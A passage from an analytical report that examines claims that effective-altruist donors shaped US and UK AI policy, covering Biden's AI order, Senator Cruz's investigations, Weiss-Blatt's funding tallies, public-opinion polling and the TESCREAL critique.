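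Other numbers in the order differ from Alstott's. He gave a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips as an example of a large one. The order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, and the best chips of 2023 performed roughly 10¹⁵, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to qualify (fewer if its owner counted less precise arithmetic). The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, which Alstott had not proposed in September.

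### Bruce Reed's part

*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile, credits Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, with creating the order. It is the most detailed profile of Reed, and it doesn't mention RAND, which would be odd if RAND had written the order. Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put Reed in charge of AI strategy. He chaired a meeting on AI, scheduled three times a week, that the national security adviser and the heads of the science office and the National Economic Council regularly attended.

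Reed had long fought social media companies before he came to AI. He had worked for Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, and had helped to write California's privacy law. He said voice cloning kept him up at night. He told the magazine that the White House worried about home-made bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do." The order's provisions on labelling AI-generated content reflect his concerns. The order also has principles on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, issues that critics had accused effective altruism of crowding out. Alexandra Reeve Givens, whose Center for Democracy & Technology had lobbied to keep the White House focused on algorithmic bias, said she was "thrilled" with its attention to current harms.

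The two accounts are compatible. Reed could have led the whole effort while specialists outside the White House drafted technical passages of one section, and a profile of him would not necessarily name everyone who sent his staff a document. But Reed's role rules out the broader claim that a funded network supplied the White House with its AI policy.

The profile also contains evidence that could support a different map. In the spring of 2023, Reed invited three experts to the White House from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit he had helped set up in 2018. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that AI would disrupt American life, and his own account is better evidence of influence than a grant to RAND. His office also worked directly with AI companies on voluntary commitments, announced in July 2023, that included third-party testing of their models. The White House was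 therefore interested in outside testing two months before Alstott recommended it to the Senate.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. On 23 January he also told officials to terminate the Biden administration's measures on advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. By May 2026, however, his advisers were considering measures similar to Biden's, according to Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026). Two weeks later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were among those who had lobbied Trump not to sign. That an administration that had campaigned against these rules came to favor some of them in office suggests that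 they appeal to governments for reasons other than who funds RAND.

### The licensing plan that went to 40 staffers

Alstott had also pushed, less openly, for a much stronger policy. On 19 April 2023 he emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed plan for Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems by licensing them. He wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" and that it was "not a RAND report", and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Politico obtained the email. Hiday confirmed its contents and said Alstott had asked for discretion because the plan wasn't final.

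That explanation is believable for a draft, but harder to accept for one that 40 congressional staffers have read. A senior RAND scientist was giving them a plan that RAND hadn't reviewed and that nobody outside the circle could criticise. RAND ordinarily tells readers who paid for its published research, but a private paper that isn't a RAND report can fall outside that rule while still benefiting from the author's job title.

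The general idea of licensing was secret only briefly. Matheny recommended it to Congress in his June testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), and in the Washington Post. Alstott's September testimony proposed reviews that could hold back a model, which comes close to licensing. Politico reported that the testimony made an impression on Senator Mitt Romney, who said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

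The email shows a deliberate attempt to persuade lawmakers, but Congress never passed a licensing law. Biden's order didn't create a licensing system either, but officials might have left one out even if Alstott had convinced all of them, because a president can't easily create a new one without Congress.

### Cruz's letters about staff on loan

The second claim is about people who went to work inside the government. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970, universities and nonprofits can lend staff to federal agencies for a limited time, usually while keeping them on their own payroll. On 1 July 2024, Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department to ask how many such people were working on AI.

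Cruz began by comparing the agencies' work with their hiring. The White House said in April 2024 that agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days of the order, yet they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. In his letter to the science foundation, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Cruz suggested that borrowed staff might explain how the agencies did so much with so few hires. The accompanying press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, left out the 180-day limit and said the agencies had completed every required action, which made the accomplishment look larger.

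The gap is fairly easy to explain. Federal agencies already employed many people who could write a report or a guideline, and Cruz's letter itself listed pausing some projects and adding to existing employees' duties as other possibilities. Borrowed staff may have done some of the work, but the hiring figures can't show whether they did.

Cruz relied on press reports for his account of the donor's role. He cited Politico's 2023 article on the fellows and a March 2024 New York Post story, which said that Dustin Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" in AI jobs at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. He concluded from this and an earlier case involving Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. Like Tim Stretton in 2023, he conflated a foundation with the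 industry. He made the same mistake more plainly in his letter to RAND, which called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI.

The letters also described the IPA as a way for agencies to get talent at no cost. But Cruz himself reported that the science foundation had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions. The request shows that such positions are common and that the government often pays for them. The lender and the agency decide in a written agreement how much of the cost each will bear.

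Cruz was right to ask for those agreements. He noted that agencies don't have to report IPA assignments to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders can't easily learn who is on loan, where they came from, or who pays them. A public register would answer most of the questions in his letters, and would also help people who think the suspicion of effective altruists is overblown.

### Who paid Ben Buchanan

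In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* made one such arrangement public. Records released under the Freedom of Information Act showed that Matheny, while serving in the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan under the IPA and asked him to help with AI policy. Matheny had been the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Buchanan ran the project on cybersecurity and AI.

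Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which together made up nearly all its funding. A CSET spokesperson told Politico in 2023 that the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. But it still needed its grants renewed, the same pressure Nancy Connell had described at Johns Hopkins.

But the same documents undercut the usual complaint about donor-funded officials, because they show that taxpayers paid for Buchanan's White House work. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of every month. He had a university job to return to, and Open Philanthropy's money had helped to build the centre he came from, but that money did not pay for his government post.

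The remaining concern is about hiring. Matheny chose someone from a centre he had founded, and officials who recruit from their own circle can end up hearing only one set of views. The article doesn't say who else could have done the job or whether Matheny considered them, so it's unclear whether that happened here. The Examiner fairly acknowledged that the ties didn't mean CSET or its donors were dictating anyone's opinions, and that donors often back people who already agree with them.

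Buchanan told the paper that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House aides. He added that the Trump administration had also used the IPA to hire AI experts.

### Two chip rules and a late letter from Anthropic

The Examiner tried to connect Buchanan's work to the interests of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. It said Buchanan was a key architect of limits on selling advanced chips to China, and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls in a letter sent soon after Trump took office in 2025. The administration then, in the Examiner's words, "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports."

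This account conflates two policies. The Commerce Department first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a separate rule, often called the diffusion rule, that limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025 but did not abolish the controls on China, although it has changed its mind about particular chips. In April 2025, for example, it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, then reversed that decision in July. Its AI Action Plan, published that same month, still called for denying advanced AI computing power to foreign adversaries.

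The timing also weakens the suggestion that Buchanan was carrying out Anthropic's wishes. The letter came more than two years after the 2022 controls, which came out several months before Anthropic released its first chatbot. The letter also came after the diffusion rule, if that is what the Examiner meant. Anthropic could have endorsed either policy without having inspired it. It might have lobbied privately for the controls before 2022, but the article offers no evidence that it did.

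Matheny had also left the White House in June 2022, four months before the first controls. He may have worked on them before leaving, and Buchanan certainly helped shape chip policy. Anthropic stands to gain from the controls because they make it harder for Chinese rivals to train competing models. Other American AI companies also stand to gain, as do the many officials in both parties who want the United States to stay ahead of China. Buchanan said that keeping the country ahead was the aim of his whole career. Because so many people wanted the same policy, a donor shared by one beneficiary and one official is very weak evidence of why the government adopted it.

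### Rishi Sunak's change of course

The British version of the claim came before Bordelon's articles. On 14 September 2023, Laurie Clarke published "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans" in Politico's European edition. Clarke linked the British prime minister's new interest in AI's most extreme dangers to people close to effective altruism. A month later, one sentence in Politico's report on the American fellows made the broader claim that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

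Sunak did change his approach. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, noted in June that a prime minister with a reputation for being pro-technology seemed to be "quickly shifting position", and that claims of an existential threat appeared to have "jolted" him. A change of position is better evidence of influence than most maps can offer, but this one is hard to attribute because several possible causes occurred within a few months.

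In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement on "the risk of extinction from AI". When Sunak announced his AI summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, the New Statesman (2026) reported. As the head of one of the world's leading AI companies, Hassabis didn't need a philanthropist's help to get a meeting in Downing Street. He also addressed the cabinet of Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, in November 2024.

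The statement isn't a fully independent explanation, however, because the Center for AI Safety organised it, and Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million in late 2022. This route from the funder to the prime minister, through a grantee and a public letter, is probably the best argument for effective-altruist influence in Britain. But the influence worked through open persuasion and depended on hundreds of signatories who had their own reasons to be worried. Some of them would presumably have raised the alarm anyway, though perhaps not together in one short statement.

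The phrase "largely dominate" is harder to defend. Sunak's Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team set up in 2023 to study advanced models, recruited from AI safety circles. Its advisory board included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with close ties to the movement, but also the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The taskforce had no power to make law, and Britain passed no law on advanced AI under Sunak.

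The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the Labour government, which had replaced Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious threats, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or free speech. Labour could easily have closed the institute, and its decision to keep it suggests that the institute was more than the project of a faction around Sunak. The new focus also moved the institute further from the issues that critics of effective altruism had wanted governments to put first.

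### Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

On 21 November 2024, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that studies how governments and companies should manage AI. He argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The act requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, company or other principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do.

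Cruz had evidence that GovAI was foreign and took part in American policy debates. In the letter, he pointed out that its leaders lived in Britain, most of its directors were foreign citizens, and its American branch had only a "virtual office". GovAI had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington. It was also about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British AI Safety Institute.

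Neither point establishes that GovAI had to register under FARA. An agent under that law must act at a foreign principal's order, request, direction or control, or do work that the principal largely directs or pays for. Cruz's letter doesn't show that the British government directed or funded GovAI's work in the United States. It cites research collaborations and a shared conference, and organisations can do both as equals. Cruz also wrote that GovAI "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent'", which would make it the party being represented, yet he concluded that GovAI itself should register. A better argument would have treated the American branch, or the staff who lobbied in Washington, as agents of the British parent. Cruz would still have had to address the law's other exemptions, since he discussed only the one for academic work.

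Cruz's letter requested documents from the department for his own investigation, including any record of GovAI's registration and its correspondence with the department. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) went further than the letter, announcing that he had asked the department to investigate.

The letter doesn't mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy. Cruz instead said that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it had listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He linked its work to European rules on disinformation and to censorship, as he had done with RAND two months earlier. His complaint was nearly the opposite of the one in Politico from Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who thought that Open Philanthropy's network was distracting lawmakers from bias and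 misinformation. Cruz saw some of the same organisations as part of a campaign to police both. He was treating as one group two sets of researchers who had spent much of 2023 arguing about which risks deserved attention.

GovAI replied that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. The Justice Department did not immediately comment. Cruz had set a deadline of 12 December, less than six weeks before Garland left office, and no enforcement action against GovAI has come to light since. The department continued to enforce FARA in 2025 but shifted its focus, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). By then Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee and had turned to another supporter of Biden's order, the Future of Privacy Forum. He asked about its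 use of federal grants to help agencies "support the equitable use of AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

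## Weiss-Blatt's funding tallies and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, added up the money, while Cruz and Bordelon looked for particular people in particular offices. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used her research to argue that effective-altruist donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Her headline figure of over $1 billion was roughly right by then, although she reached it partly by counting a gift that its recipient had mostly saved. That figure doesn't show that the donors manufactured the distrust, and the poll Sacks cited is poor evidence that they did.

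### From $500 million to $1.6 billion

Weiss-Blatt published her first total on 22 December 2023 in a Techdirt article, *2023: The Year of AI Panic*. She wrote that effective-altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. She took the data from the funders' own websites and from public grant databases such as OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which passes on donations it collects. She left out money for nearer-term concerns such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs.

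The main virtue of this method is that other people can repeat it. $500 million spread evenly over 2014 to 2023 comes to about $50 million a year. The psychologist Steven Pinker cited the figure in making a different complaint, that the same money could have saved 100,000 people from malaria.

A later summary of the public data put the total at $883 million. In March 2024, Bordelon (2024) reported in Politico's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* that the Future of Life Institute had received more than half a billion dollars from the cryptocurrency tycoon Vitalik Buterin. Weiss-Blatt pointed out on X, in a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, that neither total included this money. She put the institute's share at $665 million and revised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. In December 2024, her annual recap, *2024: AI Panic Flooded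 the Zone*, put the total at $1.6 billion.

Readers can reconstruct that sum from an endnote to the recap. Weiss-Blatt had raised the figure for Open Philanthropy's part from $735 million to about $780 million after seeing a newer chart of its grants. If the $883 million included the earlier $735 million, the other funders had supplied about $148 million, and everything adds up to $1.593 billion.

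| Part of the total | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | About $780 million | Grants in three categories, only one of them specific to AI |
| Smaller funders | About $148 million | Grants in public databases, including FTX's |
| Future of Life Institute | $665 million | One gift that the institute received in 2021 |

### Which grants count

Open Philanthropy's three categories were "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Weiss-Blatt treated them as different names for funding AI safety groups within effective altruism, but they cover more than that. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy's cross-cutting fund for catastrophic risks pays for effective-altruist fieldbuilding, academic research and career development outside its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. One grant in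 May 2024 helped pay to separate the Centre for Effective Altruism from its umbrella charity.

That fund has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. Some may be more recent than Weiss-Blatt's count, but including such grants could easily change her total by hundreds of millions. She has a reason to include them, since she thinks the movement uses global poverty to recruit students and then steers them towards AI, which she calls a "bait-and-switch". Even if she is right about recruitment, a total that includes these grants measures spending on building a movement rather than on warning people about AI.

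Double counting is a smaller problem. The Long-Term Future Fund has taken money from Open Philanthropy, so a database that lists both that money and the fund's own grants would count some dollars twice. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its own figures contain some repetition of this kind but that it is unlikely to change the overall picture. The same is probably true of Weiss-Blatt's total. Even if every dollar from the smaller funders had first come from Open Philanthropy, the $1.6 billion would fall by only about 9%. That 9% also includes the FTX grants that never arrived or that charities later returned.

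### A gift that the institute mostly saved

Adding the Future of Life Institute's $665 million is a much bigger problem, because it was money the institute received and the rest of the total is money that funders gave out. Buterin made the gift in Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency named after a breed of dog. Weiss-Blatt notes that the institute turned the tokens into dollars through FTX and its sister firm, Alameda Research. (A mapmaker could draw a line to Sam Bankman-Fried there, but it would record a sale and not a donation from him.)

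Even the size of the gift is uncertain. Tax data compiled by Siviq imply that the institute's total revenue in 2021 was about $550 million, $116 million below the headline figure for the gift alone. The price of such tokens can change sharply within days, so the gap may come from pricing them at different times.

The Future of Life Institute has spent only a small part of this. It spent $17.4 million in 2024, less than 3% of $665 million. By its own account, it raised just $85,000 from donors that year and drew the rest of its funding from its endowment. Even InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on a site critical of such groups, says that most of Buterin's donation became an endowment. Some of the spending also went to causes other than AI, with 2024 grants including about $620,000 for university research into nuclear war and $169,000 for conserving biodiversity.

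Much of the endowment no longer belongs to the institute. Its assets fell from about $537 million at the end of 2021 to $11.8 million a year later, according to the same tax data and the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, another profile based on tax filings, lists $162.6 million for setting up the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation, both related organizations. The Lightcone transfer probably happened in 2022, because Lucido's *Lightcone Foundation* shows that the foundation had $163.3 million in revenue and no expenses that year.

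These two transfers together account for little more than a third of the fall. The rest could be other grants, further transfers or market losses, and only the grants would belong in a tally of spending. An updated total would also have to exclude Lightcone's later grants, because they come out of the same gift.

She was right to draw attention to the endowment. It lets the institute campaign for years without raising more money, and the institute's spending more than doubled in 2025. But readers told that donors have "poured" a billion dollars into a cause will reasonably assume that the money has been spent.

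### Whose money was it?

Weiss-Blatt also called the whole sum effective-altruist money, which is doubtful for Buterin's gift. The Future of Life Institute says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it is not affiliated with effective altruism or longtermism. It has an obvious motive to say so while under political attack, and it does have ties to the movement's funders, including Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board. But those ties involve little money. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

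Buterin's other gifts from May 2021 are mixed evidence of effective-altruist influence. The forum post *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* lists 13,292 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for GiveWell and 1,050 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk from AI. Those are typical effective-altruist choices, but he also made a less typical gift of Shiba Inu tokens, then worth $1 billion, to Covid relief in India. One forum member, Greg Colbourn, was unsure whether effective altruists could claim credit but thought they "might well have had some influence", which seems about right.

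Weiss-Blatt made a plainer mistake about the institute's donors in her December 2023 article, which said Elon Musk supplied "nearly 90%" of its funds. According to EA Forum's *Elon Musk*, he gave $10 million in 2015 for a programme of research grants. Buterin gave $665 million, so Musk's gift was about 1.5% of their combined total.

She may have had an old or partial record of the institute's income. Her 2024 recap says it was "no longer a $2.4-million organization", which suggests that she had earlier thought it was far smaller. Journalists also had trouble describing the institute's funding. When Reuters reported in March 2023 on the institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the version in Gulf News described the institute as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", while the one on Reuters' own site called the foundation "a major donor". The error matters because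 Musk started a rival AI company, xAI, that year. Readers who believed his foundation was the institute's main funder had reason to suspect that the letter served his business interests.

### The total caught up with the claim

Weiss-Blatt's figure of "over $1 billion" became better supported with time. Her total at the end of 2024 was about $928 million without Buterin's gift. The *AI safety funder bulletin* credits Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, with about $400 million more in 2025, somewhat above the funder's own figure for its AI commitments. By the time Sacks cited her research that November, the grants had probably passed $1 billion even without the gift, at least on her broad definition.

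The figure is now out of date and too low. The funder bulletin's largest rows for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion in expected giving, before removing any overlap. That would be more in one year than Weiss-Blatt counted for the whole decade. But the 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $20 million from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Total AI safety funding is therefore a poor measure of effective-altruist funding, and will probably become a worse one.

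### Hundreds of groups and no agreed number

Weiss-Blatt also published a map of what she calls the AI existential-risk ecosystem. The map includes hundreds of separate entities, from university labs to nonprofits and blogs, according to the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Weiss-Blatt concluded that the ecosystem was "top down" and not a grassroots movement. If she means that a handful of donors pay for much of it, her data support her. She says, for example, that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds, and a group that depends so heavily on one funder has good reason to care what that funder thinks.

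Her own examples make it hard to believe that donors decide what the groups demand, as "top down" also suggests. Donors who dictated the demands would presumably have settled on one threshold, but her 2024 recap listed proposals to restrict AI models above several different sizes, measured in arithmetic operations used in training. The Center for AI Safety's threshold for banning open-source models was 10²³ operations. The Future of Life Institute wanted strict regulation to start at 10²⁵, a hundred times higher. Another group wanted to ban anything above the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The groups also disagreed about how long a pause should last, from six months to 20 years.

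Her list also included the "Action Plan" by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that suggested jail for people who release dangerous models. Weiss-Blatt introduced the list by mentioning "1.6 billion dollars from the Effective Altruism movement". In her endnote on Gladstone, she says that the US government paid for its report under a $250,000 contract.

### From a newsletter to the Pentagon

Sacks took up Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X in November 2025. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and on "propaganda money" from effective-altruist billionaires. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Weiss-Blatt had written in a 2023 article that the movement took over the AI industry, media coverage and regulation. Sacks went well beyond that by claiming it had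 also changed the minds of ordinary Americans.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it saw enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". It said it supported thoughtful, nonpartisan work on those risks. Open Philanthropy thus answered the accusation that it is against technology, but didn't say whether its money had changed public opinion.

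Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, replied more directly. He called the landscape "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made it look, and said most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers that preoccupy the billionaires. He also argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it. That is correct, but a well-founded warning can still owe most of its prominence to money, which critics of influence maps sometimes forget.

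In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism directly. Several leaders of AI companies had just called for slower development, and Trump responded that fears of AI were a hoax comparable to "Russiagate". The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian", as Scribner reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to Nolan and Forlini, who described the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The movement is a convenient target because about 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left.

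On 15 September Fox News published Mizell's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, which relayed critics' charge of a "coordinated" campaign and said Coefficient Giving was planning a $1 billion AI push. That figure was one funder's expected AI budget for a single year. Readers who had followed the story over the year could easily have confused it with the $1 billion Sacks had cited, which was the total several donors had given over a decade.

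None of these attacks came with new evidence that the donors had changed public opinion, so Sacks's case still depends on the poll.

### Did the money make Americans distrust AI?

The 44-point gap between China and the United States is real, but the two countries differ in many ways besides effective-altruist grants. A better comparison is with countries that resemble the United States but received much less of the money. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index published the same two percentages, from a survey by the polling company Ipsos, along with results for other countries. In Canada, 40% thought AI products and services did more good than harm, and in the Netherlands, 36% did. Indonesia, at 80%, and Thailand, at 77%, were close to China.

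Americans therefore look like people in other rich countries, and the Chinese look like people in other fast-growing Asian ones. Funding from the donors Weiss-Blatt names would have to explain why the Dutch are as doubtful as Americans, even though only a tiny fraction as much was spent there. Ipsos surveys people online, and its samples in China and several other developing countries are more urban and educated than the population, which probably makes those countries look keener on AI than they are.

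The trend over time also counts against Sacks. In the same index, the American figure rose by four points between 2022 and 2024. Americans therefore became slightly more positive about AI over a period that includes everything Weiss-Blatt calls the AI panic, from the two open letters to the magazine covers about the end of humanity. Opinion might have improved even more without the warnings, but Sacks would need evidence for that, such as surveys of the same people before and after they saw the funded material.

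Most of the billion also did not go to persuading the public. Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy had given $7.5 million to the popular science YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to a smaller channel, Rational Animations. The Future of Life Institute spent about $1.9 million on advertising in 2024 and $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025. These items total less than $20 million. A full count would be higher, especially if it included grants to journalists, but it would have to be many times higher for "propaganda money" to describe the whole billion fairly.

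People's stated fears are harder to interpret. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported polling by the nonprofit Seismic in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. But in the Politico poll from September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Both findings can be true, because someone who tells a pollster the risk is moderate may still worry far more about losing a job. The ranking fits Adelstein's account better than Sacks's, since a successful campaign about extinction should have moved it up the list.

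Weiss-Blatt has published evidence on the same side. In spring 2026 she wrote about a study called "Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?" in a newsletter issue headlined "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings" (listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*). She wrote that years of extinction narratives had "failed to resonate" with the public, and it is hard to see how such narratives could have turned a country against AI.

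But she also reported that the campaigners were changing their message, which weakens Adelstein's argument. The Future of Life Institute's website now warns about addiction, psychological harm to children and "wholesale job erasure". A funded campaign on those subjects would appeal to fears the public already has, so surveys in which people name jobs and children can no longer rule out that the money influenced them. The surveys still don't show that it did, since people have their own reasons to worry about work and their children.

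Nolan and Forlini observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign against doomerism. Attributing that growth to the Pentagon's posts would be a mistake, for the same reason that attributing the 39% to Moskovitz was.

### The stronger case, about officials and experts

A more modest claim is that the money changed what officials, journalists and researchers paid attention to. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions and building a talent pipeline. The spending, at $50 million a year, was small for the technology industry, but it could pay for several institutes and hundreds of salaries in a niche field of research and policy.

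The timing also supports this version. The donors had been funding the field for eight years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials suddenly wanted experts on advanced AI, and people with funded jobs, finished papers and specific proposals were ready to talk to them. Few of those people could have worked on extinction risk full-time without the grants. Some in the movement thought the effort had worked. Robert Wiblin, the research director of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in 2023 that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate".

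The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, argues more generally that the debate about existential risk did not arise organically and that a well-funded network shaped research, public discussion and political decisions. This does not explain the whole debate. As Weiss-Blatt herself noted, many signatories of the 2023 pause letter didn't believe that AI threatened human existence and signed to draw attention to other risks. The companies also had their own reasons to talk about the subject. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer damaging evidence by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future dangers. He thinks talk of extinction protects the industry from regulation,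 whereas Sacks considers it an attack on the industry.

The foundation's best example is SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models liable for severe harms. The evidence here goes beyond a shared donor, because Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, worked on the bill with its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of the centre's work, if Weiss-Blatt's 90% is right, and Wiener might well have written a weaker bill, or none, without the centre's help. So the money probably changed what California's legislature debated for much of 2024. Academics, start-ups and open-source developers organised against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

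## The TESCREAL critique: a map of ideas

Bordelon, Cruz and Weiss-Blatt tracked money and jobs, while Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI systems, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, examined beliefs. In an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they asked why so many rich people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. They answered that seven overlapping ideologies drive the effort and named them TESCREAL, after their initials. They traced all seven to eugenics, the old project of improving humanity by controlling who has children.

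The TESCREAL map puts effective altruists and many AI safety researchers in the same group as people who want AGI as fast as possible. Most of the names and dates that can be checked are right, and the two sides do share some unusual assumptions. But the claim of descent from eugenics fits effective altruism badly, and membership in the group doesn't show which laws someone wants.

### Seven ideologies and the case for joining them

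Gebru and Torres included a table that assigns people and organisations to ideologies. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* turns the table into an online diagram, with a short definition and a list of leading figures for each ideology.

| Ideology | Central idea | People Globaia lists |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom, David Pearce, Max More |
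| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespans should grow without limit, with free markets in charge | Max More, Tom Morrow, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring change too fast for people to comprehend | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply that to AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Vitalik Buterin |
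| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Longtermism | Protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves, Elon Musk |

Bostrom, a philosopher, founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote some of longtermism's founding texts. Yudkowsky started LessWrong and thinks AGI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel popularised the term AGI.

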